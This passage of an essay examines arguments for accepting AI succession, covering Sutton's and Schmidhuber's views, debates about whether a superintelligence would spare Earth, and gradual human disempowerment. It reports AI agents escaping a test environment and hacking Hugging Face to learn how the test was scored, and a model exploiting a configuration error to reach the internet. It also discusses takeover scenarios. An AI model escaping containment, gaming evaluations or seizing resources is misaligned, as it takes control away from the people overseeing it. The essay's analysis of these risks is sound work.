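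Sutton recognizes that a mind's goals can go wrong. Shortly before they discussed succession, he told Patel that a digital mind might send out copies of itself to learn things and then be taken over by viruses or "hidden goals" in what it absorbed from them. He expected this to become a major security problem. He discussed it as a threat to the AI, and did not ask what a superintelligence with hidden goals might do to the people around it.

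### What he has said since 2015

Sutton has spoken publicly about succession since at least 2015. In a talk that year, he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes him as then asking whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In Shanghai in July 2023, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

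Faggella then interviewed Sutton for a series on what a worthy successor to humanity would be. The 9 August episode was titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (The Trajectory, 2024). Sutton later made a similar point to Patel, saying that most people have little influence.

In 2025, with the authority of a new Turing Award, Sutton spoke more about politics and pride. At Edmonton, and again in Shanghai that September, he urged people to meet AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. His predictions were inconsistent. In Singapore in June he predicted that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, but three months later he told Patel that bad outcomes were possible. The later statement is probably the better guide to what he thinks, because it was more careful and he made it to an interviewer who knew the subject.

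The *Wall Street Journal* published Price's essay in October 2025. Price had asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton answered, in the passage that Slashdot reproduces. His condition for accepting human extinction was that humans were holding the universe back, but he did not explain how anyone would establish that or who would be entitled to judge it. His answer is close to the question he put to his audience in 2015.

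His remarks in 2026 sound gentler. When one of the hosts at Sequoia Capital suggested that humans would become irrelevant if Sutton's new company succeeded, he said "I don't think that's true at all" and predicted a more exciting and interesting world for them. The setting may have influenced his answer, since Sequoia is a venture capital firm and Sutton mentioned during the conversation that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day. His prediction is also compatible with humans no longer running the world.

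At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, he spoke mostly about technical matters, but China Daily's *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026) reports that he also discussed how AI might understand death. He said an AI dies when it stops running and comes back when somebody restores the power. He thought humans might also be able to rebuild their minds digitally after death one day, a view close to Moravec's.

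Sutton's position has therefore not changed, although his tone has softened. He made the milder remarks in response to milder questions, and when Price asked him about extinction, he gave much the same answer as ten years earlier. Only his timeline has clearly changed. In March 2025 he put the chance of human-like AI by 2030 at one in four. Jin (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, reports that he now gives researchers a one in ten chance of understanding intelligence by that date.

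Sutton continues to build what he expects to succeed us. On 13 July 2026 he announced that he was leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab with Javed. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Today's language models stop changing their internal connections once they are released, but Oak Lab's agent is meant to keep learning on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed conceded to Sequoia Capital that this is impossible on present hardware for a system of the size they have in mind, but he hopes it will become possible within five to ten years.

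If they succeed, the low power consumption could matter as much to Sutton's politics as to his engineering. Governments can hope to limit the computing power of AI because the most capable systems now depend on enormous data centres, which are easy to find. An agent that learned on 20 watts could run almost anywhere, so any central authority would find it very hard to control.

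## Schmidhuber's claim that superintelligent AI will lose interest in humans

Sutton asks people to welcome their successors, while Jürgen Schmidhuber mostly tells them that they have nothing to fear. His reason is that he expects superintelligent AI to lose interest in humans and therefore leave them alone. This indifference claim should matter even to people who feel no kinship with machines, since people can live quite well beside a powerful neighbour who ignores them. Because it is a prediction, it is open to contrary evidence in a way that Sutton's pride is not.

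### Why AI would ignore us

In 2017 a reporter in Berlin asked Schmidhuber whether machines might one day rule us. According to The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he answered that AIs would be fascinated by people as long as the AIs did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he said, they would care much more about other AIs, move to wherever the resources are, and have very little to do with humans.

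Schmidhuber argues partly that beings attend mostly to those who resemble them. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says people are interested in other people because they can work or compete with them. Politicians watch other politicians, and frogs are interested in other frogs. He says superintelligent AIs will likewise be interested mostly in one another, and about as interested in humans as humans are in ants. He told The Hindu that you should be afraid of somebody when you share a goal and have to fight over it, which is why man's worst enemy is another man.

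He also thinks that AIs will have little reason to stay on Earth. In the same interview, he said that there is a billion times more sunlight in space than on Earth, a figure that is right to within a factor of about two and, if anything, too low. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, at an event of the Spanish bank BBVA, Schmidhuber (2024) said that AIs that set their own goals will go where most of the matter and energy is, which is outer space, not "our little tiny biosphere". He expects them to build more robots, more AIs and self-copying factories there, and to spread through the solar system, then the galaxy, then the rest of the visible universe.

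Finally, Schmidhuber finds a single monolithic superintelligence unrealistic and expects many AIs with different goals to compete and collaborate intensely, according to the host's description of a podcast interview, Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025). In this scenario, the AIs' partners and rivals are other AIs rather than humans, so they have no motive to attack humans.

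Schmidhuber's own wording is usually milder than the headlines. Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* suggests that interest will vanish, whereas he told BCG only that AIs would be "mostly interested" in each other. The difference matters little to his argument, since an AI with slight interest in humans could still leave them in peace. He has lately talked more about the cosmos than about human safety. According to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), he spoke in Rovinj, Croatia, in May 2026 about machines that build improved versions of themselves and said that humanity may be only the beginning of the evolution of intelligence.

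Schmidhuber has never promised that humans will stay in charge. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Die Menschheit ist bloss Steigbügelhalter für etwas Grösseres* ("Humanity is merely a stirrup-holder for something greater"), he said that nobody wants to replace us, but that the history dominated by humans will probably end, which he considers natural and not bad. So even if he is entirely right that AI will lose interest in humans, they survive as bystanders, and he openly accepts this disempowerment.

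### Rewarding a machine for learning

Schmidhuber bases these predictions on artificial curiosity, a theory he has worked on since 1990. It began as a solution to a practical problem in reinforcement learning. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant charging station may wander for a very long time without a reward, and so learn nothing. Schmidhuber's solution is to reward it for finding out how its surroundings work, which gives it an incentive to explore even when it has no task it can yet perform.

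To do this, engineers need a way to measure how much the robot has learned. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) uses the length of a description of the robot's observations. If the observations contain a pattern, a program that uses the pattern can describe them in fewer bits. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that can describe thousands of falling apples without a list of every apple's positions. Schmidhuber uses "understanding" to mean finding such a pattern.

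A curious agent therefore has two parts that learn. One, the compressor, stores everything the agent has seen and done and keeps looking for a shorter way to describe it. The other chooses what to do next, and gets a reward whenever the compressor improves:

reward = bits needed before the improvement − bits needed after it

Suppose such an agent has been watching a village, and its record takes up 1,000 bits. It works out that the villagers get up at sunrise, eat at noon and go home at dusk. It no longer has to store each of these events separately, so the record shrinks to 600 bits and the agent earns a reward of 400. After much more watching, it notices a few minor habits, which shrink the record to 590 bits and earn a reward of only 10. If it expects to save 50 bits by watching a nearby river with the same effort, it will watch the river instead.

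By then the agent understands the village better than ever, but it leaves because it has almost stopped learning there. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to a particular observer when that observer can describe them briefly, and he defines how interesting they are as the rate at which the description is getting shorter. Data can therefore be beautiful but boring if their description is short and no longer shrinking. In *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (2010), he calls this learning progress the agent's "fun".

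The theory also explains why complexity alone does not hold a curious agent's attention. An agent in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees, while one watching a screen of random noise can never predict what comes next. Schmidhuber expects both to get bored because neither learns anything, even though the noise carries a great deal of information in the usual mathematical sense. A curious agent also gives up on patterns it could find if they would take more effort than patterns elsewhere.

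The same drive explains two of Schmidhuber's claims that look contradictory. He says that AIs will be very interested in us, and also that they will turn to others of their kind. The first claim is about the stage when the description shrinks from 1,000 bits to 600, and the second is about the stage when it barely shrinks at all.

The theory does not predict how long a superintelligence would stay interested in humans. People keep producing new books, quarrels and inventions, so there is always new data to study. A superintelligence might find only small variations on patterns it already knows, or it might keep finding new patterns for thousands of years. Schmidhuber sometimes suggests that the interest will last. He told the BBVA audience that even when almost all intelligence is outside human brains, AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from civilisation.

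The theory also does not predict that AIs will prefer their own kind, because the formula for the reward does not include resemblance. An agent may even learn less from a being that closely resembles it, because it could predict much of that being's behaviour by looking at itself. Other superintelligences might still be more rewarding to study than humans, since they would be more complex and would keep changing. But Schmidhuber gave BCG a different reason for AIs to be interested in each other, which is that similar beings can help or hinder each other. This reason concerns who can affect the AI's goals, and it holds whether or not the AI has anything left to learn.

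### What a curious machine might do to us

According to Metacast's description, Schmidhuber argues that AIs that do science will be fascinated by their origins and so will want to protect life rather than harm it. The argument has some merit, because a curious agent that destroyed the only inhabited planet it knew would lose the chance to learn more from it. Biologists object to clearing rainforest partly for this reason.

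Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded only for the bits it saves by compressing its observations better, regardless of how its subjects fare. Biologists have long been fascinated by frogs, and have dissected enormous numbers of them. Schmidhuber's agents also learn mainly by choosing experiments, and the most informative experiments on humans are not always ones that humans would agree to. Human researchers need ethics committees because curiosity alone does not restrain them.

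An AI's curiosity about the past would protect humans even less. The first instruction in Schmidhuber's recipe is to store everything, because the data are "holy". Once an AI had recorded human life in enough detail, it could study the record without needing living humans, as historians study ancient Rome.

This protection fades as the AI learns. The village is worth keeping when it yields 400 bits a time, but hardly worth a detour once that falls to 10. After that, it is safe only if the AI has no other use for the land, and an AI may have motives other than curiosity. Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many such systems is to solve problems set from outside, and that curiosity is there to help. An interviewer suggested to him in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that robots never get hungry. He replied that they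 certainly do, because they have to secure their power supply. Even an AI driven only by curiosity would learn faster with more computers, and would need materials and electricity for them.

### What has happened to the ants

Schmidhuber often argues that people are much cleverer than ants and have not killed them all, so beings cleverer than us need not kill us. He told BCG that ants still far outnumber humans and weigh about as much in total.

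He is right that ants far outnumber humans, but he overstates their total weight. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) combines ant counts from hundreds of studies and estimates that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or some 2.5 million for every person. Their bodies contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, roughly a fifth as much as human bodies do. Schmidhuber was probably repeating an older, rougher estimate that the two weights are about equal, which the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson popularized in the 1990s. The fivefold error does little harm to his argument, because ants are thriving on a planet that humans run.

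The figures show that ants have survived as a group, but they don't measure how particular ants fare. Builders don't check a site for nests before they dig, and the ants there die. The 20 quadrillion ants elsewhere are no help to them, just as the survival of humans on another continent would be little comfort to a person whose city lay in the path of an AI's project. Most people who hope humanity will survive also hope that they and their children will.

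Ants are also an unusually favourable example. They are tiny and breed fast, and many species thrive in gardens and under pavements. Humans are large, take about twenty years to grow up, and depend on farms, water supplies and a fairly stable climate. Large, slow-breeding animals have fared much worse than ants under human dominance. Frogs, which Schmidhuber mentioned to The Hindu as proof that cleverer beings do not exterminate others, are a poor example too. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke et al., 2023) reports that about 41 percent of amphibian species are in danger of extinction. The most common threat is habitat loss, largely to farming, even though farmers don't hate frogs and hardly think about them.

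Ants survive because people use only part of the land, could not exterminate them if they tried, and rely on living soils and forests in which ants do useful work. A superintelligence that could run its industry without a biosphere would face none of these constraints.

In the same Berlin interview, Schmidhuber gave a better reason than lack of interest for ants to be safe from humans. Asked whether AI systems could learn ethics, he said he thought so, and compared them with children, whom we punish for burning ants with a magnifying glass. The ants in this comparison are safer because an adult has taught the child not to hurt them, whereas a bored child with a magnifying glass would be a danger to them. Schmidhuber added that nobody can prove or predict that a pupil will always do the right thing, especially one who is smarter than its parents.

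### Harm without hostility

The main objection to the indifference claim is that an AI can destroy people without taking any interest in them, if it uses the matter, energy or land that they live on. Stino's *Wenn die Maschine sich selbst verbessert* reports the version of Connor Leahy, a German AI researcher who heads the campaign group ControlAI. He gives the example of a construction company that flattens an anthill to build a car park, without hating the ants. Schmidhuber also uses ants as an example, but Leahy draws the opposite lesson, that indifference to human interests is the source of the danger.

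Schmidhuber has come close to granting that AI could wipe out humans without taking any interest in them. When The Hindu's reporter asked whether humans could go extinct like the Neanderthals, he said no, but then conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. He said that at least there would be no "silly conflict" of the kind in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films. He also mocked *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, because a brain produces about thirty watts and keeping a person alive takes far more. He is right that humans would be a poor source of energy, but AI could still drive them extinct by accident or while extracting some other resource, as people destroy forests to mine the copper underneath.

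Part of the problem is that Schmidhuber's phrase about sharing goals is ambiguous. Two people who both want to be president share a goal and will fight over it. A farmer who wants to sell wheat and a herd of bison that wants to eat grass don't share a goal in that sense, but they need the same prairie. If needing the same prairie counts as sharing a goal, then humans and AIs could easily share goals, because both need energy and space. If it doesn't, then beings with no shared goals can still be deadly to each other. Either way, humans are not safe just because they are a different kind of being from the AIs.

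AI agents have already harmed outsiders they had no reason to dislike. According to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, hundreds of agents escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 and hacked into the company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

The argument from space is stronger, because space would give AIs somewhere better to go. Humans would be fairly safe if the AIs all left soon and took nothing with them, but they would begin on Earth, where the mines, factories and launch sites are. The first stages of a journey to the asteroids would use Earth's materials and energy, and industry on that scale can be dangerous before any AI has left. If AI-run factories on Earth used a hundred times as much energy as humanity does now, and got it from nuclear reactors, the waste heat alone would warm the planet roughly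 as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

"Emigrate", the word Schmidhuber used in Berlin, also suggests that the AIs would leave Earth, but software can send a copy elsewhere and stay where it is. An AI that found a thousand times more iron in the asteroid belt would have a reason to go there, but no reason to give up the iron it was already using. Similarly, Europe remained populated after Europeans settled in America. AIs far from Earth could still do it great harm, for instance by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors that left the planet in the dark.

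The existence of many AIs could help or harm humans. An AI that liked humans might defend them against the others, a protection they would lack if a single indifferent machine ruled alone. But an AI that left a useful planet untouched might lose ground to a competitor that used it, and humans could be harmed as bystanders if AIs fought each other. Schmidhuber himself made a less reassuring forecast in 2011, when he wrote that many users would give AIs goals that partly conflicted with those of humans, and that the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good.

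Schmidhuber has another reason for optimism that does not depend on AI being indifferent to humans. He told the BBVA audience that about 95 percent of AI research aims to make human lives easier and only 5 percent to improve weapons, because companies want to sell things and people buy what they think is good for them. He sees this as "a tremendous bias" towards good AI, and worries much more about hydrogen bombs. This is a fair point about AI tools, since customers can stop buying a tool that harms them. But in the same talk he distinguished tools from AIs that set their own goals, and said that only the latter would become the smartest. Customers would have no such influence over an AI that builds its own factories in the asteroid belt, because it would not be selling them anything.

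Geoffrey Hinton reaches almost the reverse of Schmidhuber's conclusion. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he said that humanity would be "toast" unless people made AI systems that really care about them. His model is a mother, who is far more capable than her baby and protects it anyway. Nobody yet knows how to build such a motive into a machine and make it last, so his proposal is still only a hope. But he correctly identifies the care that is missing from Schmidhuber's picture, because a mother who lost interest in her baby would harm it.

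### A little sunlight

Schmidhuber's defenders can still argue that even if AIs want all the energy they can get, Earth has so little of the solar system's energy that they might as well leave the planet alone.

It is easy to work out how little. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. The Sun shines in all directions, so at Earth's distance its light is spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres. The share that hits Earth is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

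πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6,371 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for Earth would still have more than 99.9999999 percent of the light.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, answered this argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compared the AI with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. About $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the sunlight. Arnault would never notice losing $77, but he still wouldn't give it to someone who wrote and asked for it, because being able to afford it doesn't give him a reason to.

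The same holds for an AI that gives humans no weight at all. If it wants more of something without limit, it prefers all of the sunlight to all but a sliver, however small the sliver. Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that humans could support themselves by trading with an AI. Even if the AI gained from the trade, humans might not earn enough to live on. When motor vehicles arrived, horses could still do some jobs, but most of those jobs were not worth the price of the hay, and the number of working horses collapsed.

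The comparison with Arnault is not perfect. Giving $77 to everyone who asked would eventually use up his fortune, so he has good reason to ignore all such requests. There is only one Earth, and an AI that spared it would not face two billion similar requests. Rich people do give money away, sometimes on a grand scale, but they give it to things they care about, which supports Yudkowsky's point.

His critics accept the logic but dispute the premise that AIs would not care about humans at all. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, had made this case in 2023, in a debate under an essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?* If sparing humans takes so few resources, an AI would need to care about them only very slightly to do it. An AI that valued human survival at a billionth of everything it could do with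 the Sun would leave the gap, since the gap would give up less than half that share, 4.5 ten-billionths. If the AI could also use the other stars of the Milky Way, of which there are at least 100 billion, it would need to care far less still.

Christiano thought it quite plausible that AIs would care slightly about humans. People have many weak preferences, and they spend small sums on protecting animals they will never see. AIs that learn from human writing and judgements might pick up something similar. Soares was less hopeful, because most ways of caring slightly about humans do not involve letting actual humans live as they wish. An AI might be content with recordings of people, or might prefer to breed more agreeable ones.

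Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, made a related complaint about Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that it refutes people who rely solely on how few resources an AI would give up by sparing humans, but not people who add that the AI might care slightly about humans or gain from trade. The trade would be with other civilisations that may exist elsewhere in the universe and dislike machines exterminating their creators. An AI might spare humans because it expects such a civilisation to reward it, even if humans have nothing to sell. This is a highly speculative reason for an AI to do anything, but it might be enough when sparing humans would take only half a billionth of the sunlight.

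Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt concludes that humans would be safe. Both think an AI might kill many people while taking power, because people could resist it or build a rival. At that stage, the danger to humans would depend on how much trouble they could cause, not on the sunlight.

The figure of 4.5 ten-billionths also covers only sunlight. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted rock and metal would give up much more by leaving Earth alone. It would probably start with Mercury and the asteroids, whose weak gravity makes it easier to lift material off them, but it could not then dismiss Earth as a negligible share of the resources. While it was still building on Earth, it would also have to keep its factories from poisoning or overheating people. The total sacrifice is still small compared with the resources of a galaxy, but much larger than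 the sunlight calculation suggests.

The best replies to Yudkowsky do not defend Schmidhuber's version of the claim. Christiano's reply depends on an AI that cares about humans a little, and Greenblatt's depends on somebody else who cares about them and has something to trade. If AIs have no interest in humans and nobody offers them anything, it does not help that leaving Earth its sunlight would take few of their resources. Slight concern might not protect much either. An AI that only barely wanted humanity to continue could keep a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, as zoos do with rare animals, which would take far fewer resources than leaving them a planet.

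## Is succession inevitable, and would that make it acceptable?

If superintelligent machines could harm people without meaning to, the obvious precaution is not to build them, or at least not yet. Sutton thinks humanity cannot make that choice. He told Patel that his four premises all seemed "clear and sure to happen": nobody governs the world, researchers will understand intelligence, they will go beyond the human level, and power goes to the most intelligent. His argument depends most on the first premise, because people who could agree to stop the research could keep the other three from coming true.

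### Agreement without a world government

Sutton is right that no organisation runs the world and that people disagree about how to run it, but they can still agree about a single technology. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, so the method might well work in humans, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a human clone. Dozens of countries prohibit attempts to make one. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, and the United States never passed a federal ban, so this restraint has held without any world authority.

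Biological weapons are a more mixed case. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them. The treaty had no inspectors to detect violations, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ-warfare programme in history after signing it. Even so, most countries have never made these weapons, and no state has used them on a large scale since the Second World War.

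Restraint failed more clearly with gene editing. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to make babies with edited genes before the safety questions were resolved. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A court sent him to prison, and the harm was limited to three children. One defector who built an uncontrollable superintelligence could do far more harm.

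Demand for AI is also much stronger. Few people need a clone, and a plague may infect the army that releases it, whereas each improvement in AI brings its makers money and military strength. But a superintelligence that nobody can control would, like a plague, endanger the country that builds it as much as that country's enemies.

An invented example shows why this matters. Two countries each value being first to a superintelligence they control at 100, a world in which neither builds one at 50, and coming second at 0. If anyone's machine escapes control, both get −100. Let p be the chance that the builder keeps control. If its rival holds back, a country that builds can expect

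100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

This is better than 50 only if p is above 0.75. If the rival is building anyway, the country faces the danger whatever it does, so it might as well try to win. When p is below 0.75, each country therefore does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. To hold back, each needs a way to check that the other is doing the same, which takes inspectors but not a world government. When p is above 0.75, each does best to build whatever the other does, and Sutton's pessimism about agreement is much more reasonable.

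Predicting succession can also help bring it about. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing, withdraw their money and so make it fail. A government that believes its rivals are bound to build superintelligence has a reason to build it too. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door, because people still decide whether to walk through it.

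### What companies and governments did in 2026

In September 2026, some of the people building the most advanced AI asked for restraint. Cawley's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted development to slow down. A day later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. More than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which warned of an enormous risk to humanity.

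The British computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that merely slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted companies to have to show that a system was safe before they could proceed, as aircraft makers must, and he read Amodei's essay as asking for such a requirement. Yoshua Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

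Companies also stopped some of their own work. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

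These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while and survive. But they were short, each company set its own terms, and OpenAI used its pause to make further training safer, not to reconsider whether to continue.

Other events of the year fit Sutton's forecast better. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now continue if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is the reasoning Sutton's argument predicts. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

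The year's events therefore give some support to Sutton's view that nobody will stop the research, but much less to his claim that nobody could. The main obstacle to stopping it was the decisions of a few politicians and executives, who can change their minds or lose their jobs.

Neither Sutton nor Schmidhuber seems to have commented publicly on the letter or the pauses. Sutton earlier told his Edmonton audience that letters asking for a pause were calls for centralised control, so he would probably dislike this one. He seems to have less reason to object to a company pausing its own training, since no central authority orders it.

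There is also an answer to his complaint that the people stoking fear of AI benefit from it. Russell told NDTV that Altman was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to own shares in, Alan Turing already expected machines to take control.

### Will researchers succeed, and keep going?

Sutton is confident that researchers will "eventually" understand intelligence. But in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he said the agent he wants to build needs reliable continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing what it already knows. The field has needed this for 40 years, and "we don't have it yet", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Even so, he thought the core design of a generally intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code. He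 had earlier estimated a one in two chance of human-like AI by 2040, according to BetaKit.

The premise may well be true, but it is little help in predicting whether succession will affect anyone now alive. Succession may also not depend on it, since engineers built today's language models without fully understanding how they work and could perhaps build a superintelligence the same way. Sutton's forecast could then still be right, but he would lose one of his reasons for pride, that people will understand what they have made.

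Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the idea of superintelligence. He told the newspaper *Libération* that the notion was not absurd, but he called it a science-fiction term and thought it harmful for such talk to dominate public debate (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, has the English version). He may be right about the debate, but this doesn't show that machines must stop at the human level. They have already passed that level in the board game Go. Patel reminded Sutton that the program AlphaGo was already better than any human player when its successor AlphaZero surpassed it. Most of life lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, so this example shows only that human ability is not a general ceiling.

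But Sutton's claim that researchers "won't stop" there is partly about what they will choose. A law or an agreement could still change that choice.

### Does power follow intelligence?

Among humans, power is only loosely related to intelligence. Robert Oppenheimer led the scientists who built the atomic bomb, but he did not decide where it was dropped, and the American government later took away his security clearance. Presidents and billionaires are seldom the most intelligent people in their countries. They have power because others obey them, or because the law protects what they own.

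Differences between species are a better guide to superintelligence. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could make them extinct, because they cannot conceive of a nuclear weapon. A mind that far ahead of ours might find ways to gain power that we could not anticipate. But it would begin with only the property, legal rights and electricity that people gave it. Whether it could turn intelligence into power would depend partly on how much people connected it to and whether they could still disconnect it.

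Sutton's premise is too strong, because intelligence can't bring power without resources. This is only somewhat reassuring, since people may have strong reasons to give AI those resources.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how this could happen without a sudden leap in ability or a machine that schemes to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 percent of the economy's output and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies depend on people as both workers and customers. Governments depend on taxpayers, and on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology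 has needed living believers, which limits the damage it can do before it dies out.

AI could gradually end the dependence of companies and governments on people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and companies produce less for them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits starts to resemble an oil state, which can buy the loyalty of its army and elite and give less attention to everyone else. It might support its unemployed citizens, but they would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. AI companies could also use their profits to lobby against restrictions.

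In the milder outcome, humans stay rich but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Owning shares might not protect them for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its initially strong position. They consider permanent human disempowerment an existential catastrophe and think it could end in extinction.

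This is also the best answer to Sutton's remark that most people have no influence anyway. A nurse who never votes still has some, because the government needs her taxes and the hospital needs her work. She would lose this influence if machines replaced her, even if she kept her right to vote. No central authority directs the process. Companies and governments each follow their own interests, much as Sutton recommends, and together produce a result that hardly anyone chose.

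Jedlička objects that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People who lose their jobs organise and elect different governments, and he expects serious social conflict, perhaps before the most powerful AI arrives. The warnings and resignations of 2026 may be an early sign of this. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to wear it down. They are more convincing about the later stages, when employers no longer need workers and strikes stop working, but Jedlička's point is stronger for the years before that.

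Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable either. They suggest tracking how much influence humans have left, taxing AI revenues and restricting what AI systems may own. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing influence.

### From "will happen" to "should be accepted"

Sutton expects power to drift towards AI and tells people to be proud of it, while Kulveit's group expects the same drift and calls it a catastrophe. The forecast alone doesn't show which of them is right. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton suggests that the universe is bound to develop in this direction, and concludes that AI therefore "should be embraced".

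Even if succession is inevitable, its inevitability would not make it acceptable. Every person will die, but when and how they die matters a great deal to them, and we don't excuse a murderer because the victim was mortal. Succession could likewise come in 2040 or in 2400, with people's consent or against their will, and with humans alive afterwards or not. Sutton's argument leaves all these possibilities open, so someone who accepts every premise can still argue about when succession should happen, whether it requires consent, and whether humans should survive it.

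If succession cannot be prevented, nobody is to blame for failing to prevent it, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. People might also be happier if they made peace with it. But a doctor may not poison a patient who is going to die anyway, and people who bring succession forward are responsible for the time they take away. At about 130 million births a year, a fifty-year delay would allow more than six billion people to be born into a world that humans still ran.

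A researcher may reply that somebody else would have done the same work a few months later, which is often true and limits what she can achieve by resigning. But Sutton urges the whole field to embrace what it is building, and the reply is not true of all researchers together.

### Sutton's best reply

Sutton has a better argument than inevitability for not trying to control the long-run future. He warned Patel that people who insist on having it their way will end up in conflict. There are many historical examples, from the wars of religion to revolutionary governments that sacrificed living people for a planned society. Sutton also said in Edmonton that humans often "suck" at cooperation. An authority able to prevent superintelligence forever would have to monitor powerful computers everywhere, and whoever ran it could use that power to impose their values on everyone else.

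This is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide ban, and to building one group's ideals into a superintelligence. It is a much weaker objection to delay. If people postpone superintelligence, later generations can still build it, but they cannot undo the decision to build it once machines have power that nobody can take back. Someone who does not want the present generation to settle the future should worry about that too.

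Leaving AI development alone also risks conflict and concentrated power. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first, and anyone who managed to control the first superintelligence could have more power than any inspectorate. Russell's safety conditions, or a temporary limit on the largest training runs, would require far less authority than a permanent ban. Nuclear inspectors already visit reactors without governing the countries that own them, and inspectors could visit today's data centres in the same way. They would struggle, however, to find the 20-watt agents that Oak Lab hopes to build.

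## Would AI successors preserve anything of value?

Some philosophers think AI successors could lead lives as good as ours or far better, so the world would still be worth having after the last human died. They reject the belief that a world run by AI would be worse than one run by humans, which underlies much of the case for delaying superintelligence. Many of their critics agree that machines could lead such lives, but doubt that the machines people are likely to build will.

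### Minds made of something else

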